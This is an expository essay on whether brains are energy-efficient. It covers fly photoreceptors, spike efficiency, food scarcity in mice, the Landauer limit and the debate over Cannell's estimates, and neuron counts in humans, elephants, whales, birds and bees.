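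Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared photoreceptors from two species of fruit fly and two larger, faster fliers, a blowfly and a flesh fly. They inserted an electrode into a photoreceptor and showed the eye the same flickering light many times. They took the average response as the signal and the variation around it as the noise, and used these to calculate the information rate. They also measured the membrane's voltage and resistance, from which they worked out how many ions were flowing and how much ATP would be needed to pump them back. For the blowfly they got 7 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second, close to the 6.5 × 10⁹ that other researchers had derived from the retina's oxygen consumption.

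In bright light, the photoreceptors of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* transmitted about 200 bits per second, and those of the large flies transmitted about 1,000. The large flies' cells used about 25 times as much energy, or about five times as much per bit. When they transmitted no faster than the fruit fly's cells, they used about ten times as much energy per bit, mainly because a high-capacity cell uses more energy even in the dark. Across the four species, energy use rose roughly with the 1.7th power of the maximum information rate, so doubling that rate would take more than three times the energy.

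If selection simply maximised bits per joule, the large flies would have slow photoreceptors like those of *Drosophila melanogaster*. Their fast photoreceptors fit the weak claim if seeing rapid changes benefits a fast flier enough to justify the extra energy. Because capacity uses so much energy, selection should also remove it where it brings little benefit. Consistent with this, male blowflies' forward-facing photoreceptors, which have better optics, have higher information rates than those facing sideways and backwards. However, comparing the four species provides little more than one independent contrast, because the two fruit flies are close relatives, and so are the blowfly and the flesh fly.

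The families of the two large flies differ in the same way, but by less. *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code* reports that H1, a neuron that responds to motion, transmits 20 per cent more information in blowflies than in flesh flies but fires about 45 per cent more often. The flesh fly's neuron therefore conveys more information per spike.

### Spikes in squid and mammals

Physiologists first worked out how spikes arise by studying the squid's giant axon, which turned out to waste energy. During a spike, sodium flows in and raises the voltage, then potassium flows out and lowers it. In the squid these flows overlap, so much of the sodium only cancels out the potassium that is leaving, and the pumps still have to remove that sodium afterwards. In The Scientist's *Neurons don't waste energy*, the neuroscientist Michael Häusser compares this to "hitting the gas and the brake at the same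 time".

Researchers estimating the brain's energy budget long assumed that mammalian spikes were equally wasteful. In *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009), Alle and colleagues measured the currents in thin axons from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found that each spike let in only 1.3 times the minimum sodium needed. The sodium current in these axons stops quickly and the potassium current starts late, so the two hardly overlap.

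However, the contrast between efficient mammalian neurons and wasteful squid neurons is not clear-cut. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) compared computer models of seven kinds of neuron in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates*. They defined efficiency as the minimum sodium needed for a spike of a given height divided by the sodium that actually enters. For six of the models, they then used an algorithm to vary the number and speed of the ion channels to find a spike of the same height that used less energy.

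| Neuron | Efficiency | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon at 6.3 °C | 9% | 37% |
| Crab leg motor neuron | 29% | 63% |
| Honeybee Kenyon cell | 33% | 50% |
| Mouse fast-spiking cortical neuron | 41% | 57% |
| Rat hippocampal interneuron | 74% | 95% |
| Mouse thalamocortical neuron | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The thalamocortical neuron, which relays signals to the cortex, is some of the best evidence for the strong claim. The algorithm found almost no way to save energy in a model of this cell, although earlier researchers had built the model to reproduce the cell's electrical behaviour, not to save energy. But this result covers only the ion flows in one kind of cell. The algorithm found large savings in most of the other cells, though it didn't check whether real channel proteins could have every combination of properties it tried.

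Some of the apparent waste has a function. Fast-spiking neurons don't shut down their sodium channels completely, which increases the overlap between sodium and potassium currents but lets the neurons fire again sooner. The squid's giant axon triggers escape from predators, and the extra current makes its spikes travel faster. According to a model that Sengupta and colleagues cite, the axon's diameter and channel density come close to minimising the energy needed for that speed. The axon also fires rarely, so even a large saving per spike would barely change the squid's total energy use.

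These explanations support the weak claim, because in each the organism gains something in return for a less efficient spike. But they came after physiologists knew that the squid's spike was inefficient, so the earlier objection to explaining waste by hidden benefits applies to them. A better test would be to predict how much the currents overlap in neurons that nobody has measured, using only how fast and how often those neurons need to fire.

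Temperature also accounts for some of the difference in efficiency between squid and mammals. Ion channels work faster when warm, which reduces the overlap. Warming the squid model from 6.3 to 18 °C raises its efficiency from 9 to about 25 per cent without any change in its design. Part of mammals' efficiency may therefore be a by-product of their warm bodies. Warmth can't be the whole explanation, because the models of mammalian neurons used recordings made at room temperature, and three of the four were still more than 70 per cent efficient.

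More efficient spikes do not necessarily reduce the brain's total energy use. Sengupta and colleagues estimate that rodent cortex with efficient spikes can sustain 6.8 spikes per second, using the same energy that would support only 4 per second if the spikes were squid-like. An animal may benefit more from the extra signals than from needing less food.

### What hungry animals give up

If the weak claim is right, the best balance between energy and performance should shift when food is scarce. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) looked for this shift in male mice in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*. They restricted the animals' food for two to three weeks, bringing them down to 85 per cent of their body weight. Before each recording, the mice could eat until they were full, so that the results would reflect long-term scarcity rather than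 immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched a film of natural scenes.

In food-restricted mice, the currents at excitatory synapses were 29 per cent smaller than in mice with unlimited food, and so was the ATP needed to reverse them. Measurements with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the cortex was using ATP more slowly. The neurons still fired as often, because their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold and a given current changed their voltage more. As a result, random fluctuations triggered more spikes at the wrong moments. Neurons responded to a 32 per cent broader range of orientations, and the mice were worse at distinguishing similar images. Extra leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision.

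This is good evidence for the weak claim. The cortex can run on less energy, but when the body has enough fat, the cortex uses more and processes visual information more precisely. The experiment doesn't settle the strong claim, because the hungry mice's neurons also conveyed less precise information. The cortex may have been as efficient as possible at both levels of precision, or at neither. The effect is also not universal. *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a follow-up study, reports a difference between the sexes.

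The mouse experiment also doesn't show that saving energy in the brain helps a hungry animal survive. Padamsey and colleagues cite fruit fly experiments that come closer to showing this. Starved flies shut down the neural pathways for forming long-term memories. When researchers reactivated those pathways, the flies formed memories again, but fewer of them survived. Changing what the nervous system did directly affected survival, a major part of fitness.

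### Brain size and body energy

Animals that no longer need a sense often lose much of the tissue that serves it. Blind mole rats live underground, and the visual pathways in their brains have shrunk. Mexican cavefish have lost their eyes. Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision takes about 15 per cent of the resting energy of a one-gram sighted fish of the same species, and about 5 per cent in a larger one. In a cave with little food, selection could easily act on a saving of that size. But eyes can also disappear because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them. Some genetic changes that shrink cavefish eyes also produce more taste buds, so selection for taste could have shrunk the eyes too. The cavefish therefore support the weak claim, though it's unclear how much of the eye loss was due to saving energy.

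A breeding experiment removes some of this uncertainty, because the researchers choose which trait to select. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. Large-brained females did better in a test of numerical learning, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The experiment doesn't show that energy was the only link between larger brains and reduced reproduction.

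The guppies' smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which Aiello and Wheeler proposed in 1995. They argued that humans could evolve large brains without a higher resting metabolism because our guts, which also use a lot of energy, became smaller. Navarrete and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on 100 species of mammals. After accounting for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for the gut, or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, to be smaller in species with larger brains. Those species did tend to have less body fat. The result is evidence against a general trade-off between gut size and brain size, but energy could still limit brain size, since an animal might also support a larger brain by finding better food, using less energy to move or reproducing more slowly.

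Biologists also disagree about how changing environments affect brain size. Some think larger brains help animals cope with change, while others think large brains need too much energy in lean seasons. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) cites studies of frogs, marsupials and other mammals, which often have smaller brains in more seasonal habitats. It also describes a simulation at the University of Cape Town in which artificial neural networks controlled agents that searched a grid for food and had to avoid poison. The agents could tell food from poison by colour, but the colours changed with the season, and each agent lived through one to four seasons. The networks evolved for 400 generations, and at each step agents lost either a fixed amount of energy or an amount that grew in proportion to the network's size.

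Penalising network size led to smaller networks in all four environments, with no significant difference in how much food the agents gathered. With the penalty, networks were also smaller when there were four seasons than when there were one or two, apparently because agents in changing environments found less food and could not support large networks. Without the penalty, the number of seasons did not significantly affect network size.

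The simulation shows that selection can remove parts of a network that contribute little if those parts reduce fitness. It can't show how strongly energy affected real brains, because the researchers chose the fitness penalty for network size themselves. Mutations could also add artificial neurons but not directly delete them, which may be the only reason networks grew when there was no penalty.

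Humans instead evolved a larger brain that uses more energy. The added tissue may also use an unusually large amount of energy for its weight. Castrillon and colleagues (2023) scanned 30 people, simultaneously measuring glucose consumption and signalling across the cortex. The Conversation reports that the regions that expanded most in human evolution, which serve functions such as planning and memory, used about 67 per cent more energy per gram than the networks for sensation and movement, possibly because they rely more on chemicals such as serotonin and noradrenaline, which regulate how readily neurons communicate.

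This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection simply minimised the brain's energy use. It fits the weak claim well if the abilities these regions provide helped our ancestors get more food or raise more children. The strong claim could still be true of these regions, because it concerns energy per computation, and nobody has measured how much computation a gram of this tissue performs.

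## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computation?

Physics offers another way to test the strong claim, because some steps of a computation must release a minimum amount of heat. If the brain ran close to that minimum, neither evolution nor engineers could do the same work with much less energy. Published estimates put the brain at 1.3 to 10¹¹ times the minimum.

### The Landauer limit

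In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to release heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit means setting a memory to 0 whatever it held before. The memory could be in either of two states beforehand, but afterwards it can be in only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of states open to the memory and its surroundings together can't shrink. The surroundings therefore have to gain what the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat that suffices is

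E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the prediction in 2012 with a microscopic bead that could sit in either of two traps. The more slowly they reset it, the closer the heat came to the limit.

Dividing 20 watts by this energy gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²² because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. The formula gives that value if you use the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so it is probably a mistake, but it only makes the result a little more than twice as large.

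The result is an upper limit on how many bits the brain can erase per second, and it would be the same for any other 20-watt object at body temperature, including a heating pad, which computes nothing. To find out how close the brain comes to this limit, we would have to count the bits it actually erases, which we can't work out from its power consumption.

The limit also applies only when information is lost. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the least energy a computation needs is kT multiplied by the drop in entropy, a measure of how many states remain possible. Any other energy a real device dissipates adds to this minimum. An operation that loses no information causes no drop in entropy, so a computer built entirely from such operations would have no minimum energy per operation. Engineers call this reversible computing.

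Georgiev and colleagues claim that the cortex computes at the Landauer limit, performing over 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second. They count each proton tunnelling through the voltage-sensing part of an ion channel as one operation. At the limit, that many operations would release 3.6 watts. But a spike involves a great many channels, which open because their neighbours have opened. The spike delivers only one message to the next cell, so counting every channel as a separate operation counts the same message many times.

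### Cannell's argument and the replies

Jacob Cannell made a more detailed case in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. He argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size, which would leave AI hardware little room to improve once it matched the brain. He later cited this estimate to argue against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude.

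Cannell starts with the energy needed for a reliable bit. If a barrier of energy E separates a memory's two states, heat flips the memory with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). When E is only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that probability is one half, and the memory is useless. Cannell therefore assumes 0.1 electronvolts for rough signals and 1 electronvolt for reliable ones. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature.

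*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier while the memory holds it, but erasing the bit need not turn all of that energy into heat. A machine could recover most of it, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes, and lose only kT ln 2 however reliable the bit had been. This point comes from a paper by the engineer Michael Frank that Cannell had cited. Cannell replied, correctly, that no conventional computer recovers the energy, and neurons don't recover it either.

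Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal loses one bit's energy at every tile. Sending one bit one millimetre therefore takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Wires in real chips use about that much, which he takes as confirmation. For the brain, he assumes about 10⁹ metres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits per second, and gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

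The critic replied that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires carry current without resistance. Steven Byrnes, another critic, objected to treating a wire as a row of tiles. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises along its whole length together. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each tile.

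*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a counterexample by a commenter called spxtr. If 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The remaining signal can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so the cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, and a real receiver would extract fewer bits. But the cable is ordinary metal, so Cannell can't dismiss it as exotic technology. His figure may describe thin wires on chips well without being a physical minimum.

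Even if the tile model were right, 10 bits per second seems too many for a cortical neuron. On Lennie's energy budget, the average cortical neuron fires about once every six seconds, so each spike would have to carry 60 bits. At 1 bit per second, Cannell's minimum for the wires would be a tenth as large.

Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, a device that represents a number by the size of a current instead of by a string of digits. A flow of N ions fluctuates by about √N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes roughly 256², or 65,000, ions. At 0.1 electronvolts per ion, one multiplication uses over 6,000 electronvolts, and all the brain's synapses together need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell notes that 65,000 is close to estimates of how many ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse.

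The critic objected that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes at least 0.3 electronvolts. Cannell called this nonsense, because a digital multiplier contains many switches with wires between them, and each needs enough energy to be reliable. He estimates that conventional digital circuits start to use less energy than analogue ones only at about 8 bits.

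His result also depends on the precision he assumes. He cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, and a 5-bit synapse would need only about 1,000 ions, 1/64 as many as an 8-bit synapse. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

Together, wires and synapses need at least roughly 0.2 to 2 watts, which Cannell compares with a 10-watt brain. But the brain takes in 20 watts, nearly all of which leaves as heat, and by that figure it uses 10 to 100 times the minimum. Cannell also acknowledges that a smaller brain with shorter wires could be a few orders of magnitude more efficient.

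In the comments on his critic's post, Cannell explained that he meant the limits of conventional computing, the kind that people know how to build and that brains use. He agreed that he should say so every time. He doubted that reversible computers would ever be practical at room temperature. The critic objected that this treats an engineering judgement as if it were as certain as thermodynamics. A new kind of wire could overturn a limit that assumes today's wires, so such a limit is much less certain than the second law.

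The dispute led to a prize contest, which drew over a hundred technical comments. Byrnes, Ege Erdil and a user called DaemonicSigil each won $150, partly funded by Cannell, for new and substantial arguments. The organiser, who described himself as a layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's views. After the contest, he was much more sceptical of them and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

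Cannell's essay gives a plausible estimate of what a machine would need if it worked much as a brain or a present-day chip does, but it doesn't show that a much more efficient machine is physically impossible.

### Counting the bits in neurons

Another approach compares the information that neurons handle with the energy they use. The brain is much further from the physical limit by this measure. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) called the gap a "disturbing, contradictory observation" for the view that evolution has optimised the brain's energy use.

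Levy and Calvert tried to explain the gap between the brain and the physical limits by separating computation from communication. They count a neuron as computing when it adds up its inputs until it reaches the threshold for a spike, and as communicating when it sends the spike along the axon and releases transmitter at the synapses. Their first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated that communication in the cortex uses over 20 times as much energy as computation. The published audit raised this to 35 times.

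Communication doesn't explain the gap to the Landauer limit, however, because the factor of 10⁸ that Levy and Calvert report is for computation alone. As a rough check, 0.1 watts shared among 19 billion cortical neurons is about 5 × 10⁻¹² watts each. By the first draft's estimate, a neuron can briefly convey more than 7 bits per second. At 7 bits per second, each bit would use about 8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times the limit. Including the energy for communication would raise the gap to about 10¹⁰.

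Levy and Calvert nevertheless think that selection has tuned neurons for bits per joule. They used two methods to predict how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire, and got 2,500 and 2,000. The agreement is some evidence that neurons have about the most efficient number of synapses, given how they otherwise work. A neuron can be close to the best design for a neuron and still use 10⁸ times the energy that physics requires.

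Measurements in flies give similar results. *Brain activity and cognition*, a review, reports that blowflies use 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information and equates this with 10,000 ATP molecules. But one ATP molecule releases at most about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so 10,000 would release at most about 10⁻¹⁵. The mismatch seems to come from confusing the estimates by Laughlin's group for synapses and photoreceptors. By those estimates, a synapse uses up to about 300,000 times the Landauer limit and a photoreceptor at least 10⁷ times.

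Sandberg estimated the brain's information loss from how neural activity unfolds. In a network of neurons, small differences in the starting state can grow until they change which cells fire. Other differences die out, so several past states lead to the same present one and the network loses information about its past. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf calculated that, in networks of simple model neurons, small differences grow at a rate of about 1 bit per neuron per spike. Sandberg used this rate as an estimate of the information lost. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once per second, the brain loses 10¹¹ bits per second. The Landauer limit for this loss is less than a billionth of a watt, and the brain uses 10¹¹ times as much.

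Another calculation in the same paper gives nearly the opposite result. Sandberg divided his ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second among all the brain's synapses, which gave 20 million per second for each. A detailed simulation of the ion currents in one small piece of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. If a synapse does the equivalent of that work, and each FLOP erases one bit, it uses only about 17 times the minimum energy. Sandberg concluded that synapses are "actually fairly computationally efficient". But he also mentioned a simpler model that needs about a hundredth as many operations, which would put the synapse at over 1,500 times the minimum. The result depends on how much arithmetic a programmer chooses to use in the simulation, and synapses don't do that kind of arithmetic.

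Physicists who have considered the question mostly expect a large gap between the brain and the physical limits. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit down an axon. He expected this to be far from the limit, though he said he didn't know. Another physicist, Jess Riedel, said that the nerves that tell a leg to kick send only a few bits, such as how strongly to contract the muscle, but use vastly more energy than the limit requires. He attributed part of this to redundancy, which a system with so many parts needs.

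Some processes in living cells come close to the limit. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017), Christopher Kempes, Wolpert and two colleagues found that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, operate only about one order of magnitude above the Landauer limit. A ribosome picks each building block from 20 kinds, which takes 4.3 bits and so at least 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. It uses the energy of about four ATP molecules for each pick, which is roughly 15 to 30 times the minimum.

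The size and speed of their signals are a more likely reason that neurons use so much energy per bit, since the chemistry of life doesn't explain it. A ribosome handles one molecule at a time, while a spike has to change the voltage along centimetres of fibre within milliseconds, which takes enormous numbers of ions. The 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP that Lennie estimated for one cortical spike would be enough to erase at least 4 × 10¹⁰ bits at the Landauer limit.

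### A claimed efficiency of 79 per cent

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim that the brain has reached 79 per cent of the maximum efficiency physically possible. In their model, groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They estimate that a brain built this way could perform the equivalent of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that these operations would need at least 2.37 watts. They get 79 per cent by dividing this minimum by the roughly 3 watts the brain uses for computing and communicating.

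To get 2.37 watts, they assume that each operation erases 128 bits, because it takes in two numbers of 64 bits each. This assumption largely determines the result:

| Bits erased per operation | Minimum power | Share of 3 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 W | 0.6% |
| 128 | 2.37 W | 79% |
| 162 | 3 W | 100% |
| 2,800 | 52 W | impossible |

The last row is plausible for a conventional chip. To multiply two 64-bit numbers, a simple circuit combines each of 53 digits in one with each of 53 in the other, or about 2,800 pairs. A brain that erased one bit for each pair would need more power than it has. Neurons don't take in 64-bit numbers, so nothing about them favours 128 over the other values.

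The number of operations is no more reliable. Ma and Guo derive it from the brain's storage capacity, assuming that the brain works through its entire memory every 50 milliseconds. They calculate that capacity by assuming that neurons can distinguish spikes 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart, the Planck time, which they treat as the physical limit of time resolution. A spike lasts about a millisecond. They also give a more conservative storage estimate, about 900 times smaller, which lowers the efficiency from 79 to 0.09 per cent when used in the same formulas.

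They treat the 79 per cent as support for their model of the brain, but staying below the ceiling only means that the model doesn't contradict the Landauer limit. A model with a millionth of the operations would also stay below it. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* gives the same figures but cautions that the estimated limit is "merely a rough reference".

### What counts as an erased bit

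The estimates differ mainly in which events they count as bits, though they also divide by different amounts of power.

| Estimate | What it counts | Power | Times above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | 128 bits for each of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second | 3 W | 1.3 |
| Cannell | Reliable signals in wires and 8-bit synapses | 10 W | about 10 |
| Sandberg, simulated synapses | One bit per FLOP of a detailed simulation | 20 W | 17 |
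| Levy and Calvert | What a neuron's output conveys about its inputs | 0.1 W | 10⁸ |
| Sandberg, information loss | One bit per neuron per spike | 20 W | 10¹¹ |

The large gaps come from counting the information that neurons demonstrably pass on. The small ones, apart from Cannell's, come from counting the operations of a computer model and assuming that the brain does equivalent work. Measured information is the better basis, but it may be incomplete, because counting only spikes misses the information that a synapse overwrites when it changes strength. However, to close a gap of 10¹¹, the brain would have to erase 10¹¹ bits for every spike, and nobody has identified a process that erases anywhere near that many.

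*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes rules for reporting bits per joule that would reveal such differences. Researchers would state which energy flows they include, what they count as information and at what precision, how long the measurement lasts, and whether the system returns to its starting condition. They would also report bits per second, because a device can approach the Landauer limit by running extremely slowly.

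Energy use has to be measured until the system returns to its starting condition, because otherwise the measurement can leave out energy spent preparing the system. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a device that copies data into blank memory. Copying loses no information, so a slow enough device could do it with almost no heat and seem to store unlimited bits per joule, but only if the energy used to blank the memory beforehand is ignored. Likewise, a fair measurement of a spike's energy use has to include the ATP that the pumps use afterwards to restore the starting condition.

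Even with these rules, the measured efficiency depends on the chosen test. In the same paper's example, a language model with 1 billion parameters predicts text better than one with 410 million, saving about 0.45 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Training the larger model used an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more. Over a test text of a billion tokens, the improvement is 0.1 bits per joule of extra training energy. A text twice as long would have given 0.2. Systems can still be meaningfully compared on the same test, but their distance from the Landauer limit depends on the text's length.

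Cannell's estimate also differs from the others in comparing the brain with an engineering limit. The Landauer limit applies to every machine that erases bits, whatever it is made of, while Cannell's limit applies only to machines that send signals through ordinary wires and don't recover the energy. Neurons face even tighter limits because they must signal by moving ions through membranes. If selection had brought neurons to those limits, the strong claim about evolution would be true despite the brain being a factor of 10⁸ from the Landauer limit. But those limits wouldn't apply to a machine made of metal and silicon, which doesn't move ions through membranes.

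## What does a count of neurons measure?

To estimate how much energy one neuron uses, you divide the brain's power by its number of neurons. Many writers also use the number of neurons to measure how intelligent an animal can be, or how large an artificial network must be to match a brain. That works only if each neuron contributes about as much as any other, and if a neuron is equivalent to a fixed number of units in an artificial network.

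### How anatomists count neurons

Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, and then settled at 100 billion without any clear source. In stereology, the usual method, researchers count cells in small, randomly placed volumes of intact tissue. This takes a long time, and neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others.

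The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids the second problem by destroying the tissue's structure. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, and a fluorescent dye makes them visible under a microscope. The researchers count the nuclei in four tiny samples and scale the count up to the full volume. To separate neurons from other cells, they add an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and check what fraction of at least 500 nuclei carries it.

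Suppose a 100-nanolitre sample contains 150 nuclei. A millilitre then contains 1.5 million, and 200 millilitres contain 300 million. If 40 per cent of the nuclei carry NeuN, the block had 120 million neurons.

A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals. In humans, the fractionator and stereology agree fairly well. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* found that the fractionator's results for the human brain, excluding the cerebellum, were within the normal range for stereology.

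The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who used the fractionator on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out from the published average, spread and range that the four counts must have been 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Four brains can't fix the average for all men very precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

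μ ± t × δ/√n,

where μ is the average of the sample, δ its standard deviation, n the number of brains and t a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. With δ = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the margin is 13 billion, so the average could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion.

Goriely found only one other study of whole human brains. Lent's group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion neurons, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams compared with 1,509. Adjusting their average for brain weight would give 79 billion, but the women with heavier brains did not have more neurons. Age, sex or differences between the laboratories might also explain the gap. Goriely concludes that we do not know how many neurons the human brain has.

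I would not use the estimate of 86 billion neurons to compare two groups of people, but it is accurate enough for comparing brains with machines. Estimates of the number of synapses differ tenfold, which matters far more for that comparison.

### Elephants, whales, birds and bees

The total number of neurons in a brain does not measure intelligence, or elephants would be well ahead of us. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one male African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as a human cortex, although it weighed more than twice as much. Mammals typically have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but this elephant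 had 45. The extra neurons in the cerebellum may control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues took this as support for the view that the number of cortical neurons explains why humans are cognitively superior. They had previously proposed that cognitive ability is related to the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant ranks far above humans. The paper cites evidence that the cerebellum contributes to cognition, though leaving it out may still be right. Because researchers adjusted the measure to fit the elephant, it also needs testing on other animals.

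The fractionator gives these numbers for the cortex:

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

This ranking is more believable than a ranking by brain weight because it puts humans first and chimpanzees second. It also puts giraffes level with macaques, which few people would have predicted.

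Whales seemed to be the clearest counterexample. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate that ten long-finned pilot whales had an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. This is almost twice the number the same method gives for humans. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. An earlier stereological estimate for the minke whale was 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times what they found with the fractionator. They predict about 3.0 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, using a formula that relates brain weight to cortical neurons in whales and their hoofed relatives. The formula gives about 3.5 billion for the brains that Mortensen and colleagues weighed, which averaged 3.6 kilograms.

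Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues attribute the tenfold gap to the stereologists sampling too little tissue. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain, and the pilot whale study about 198. But small samples can't fully explain the gap, because a random sample of 198 cells has an error of only about 7 per cent, and the results for the ten pilot whales all fell between 29 and 46 billion. Sampling the wrong places wouldn't explain it either if pilot whales resemble the minke, whose densest block of cortex had only about twice the average density. The size of the gap suggests a systematic error in one of the methods, perhaps in which cells it counts as neurons.

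The lower figures still seem more likely to be right. They fit the pattern in other mammals, and the two methods gave roughly similar numbers for the minke's other brain cells. But the minke count is double the number found in half of one brain, and the pilot whale figure is a prediction. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, had earlier used whales to argue against relying on neuron counts. They withdrew that argument after the minke result but kept their wider doubts.

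The counterpart of the cortex in birds is the pallium, a part of the forebrain. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues showed in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A larger share of the birds' neurons is also in the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for each neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, while mammals have 0.26 in the cortex. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque, although the macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

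These counts make it less puzzling that some birds are so clever, but the birds still don't fit the ranking. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens and great apes perform similarly on tests. Yet a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, and a chimpanzee has at least five times as many in its cortex. Either the tests don't measure what apes do better, or something other than the count matters a lot.

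Honeybees have no cortex, and a worker's whole brain has fewer than a million neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives a count of 810,000, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000. With this brain, a worker learns where flowers are, finds her way home and directs other bees to the food. Drones do not forage, yet they have about 1,150,000 neurons. Some tiny wasps and beetles fly, mate and search for hosts with brains of 10,000 cells or fewer.

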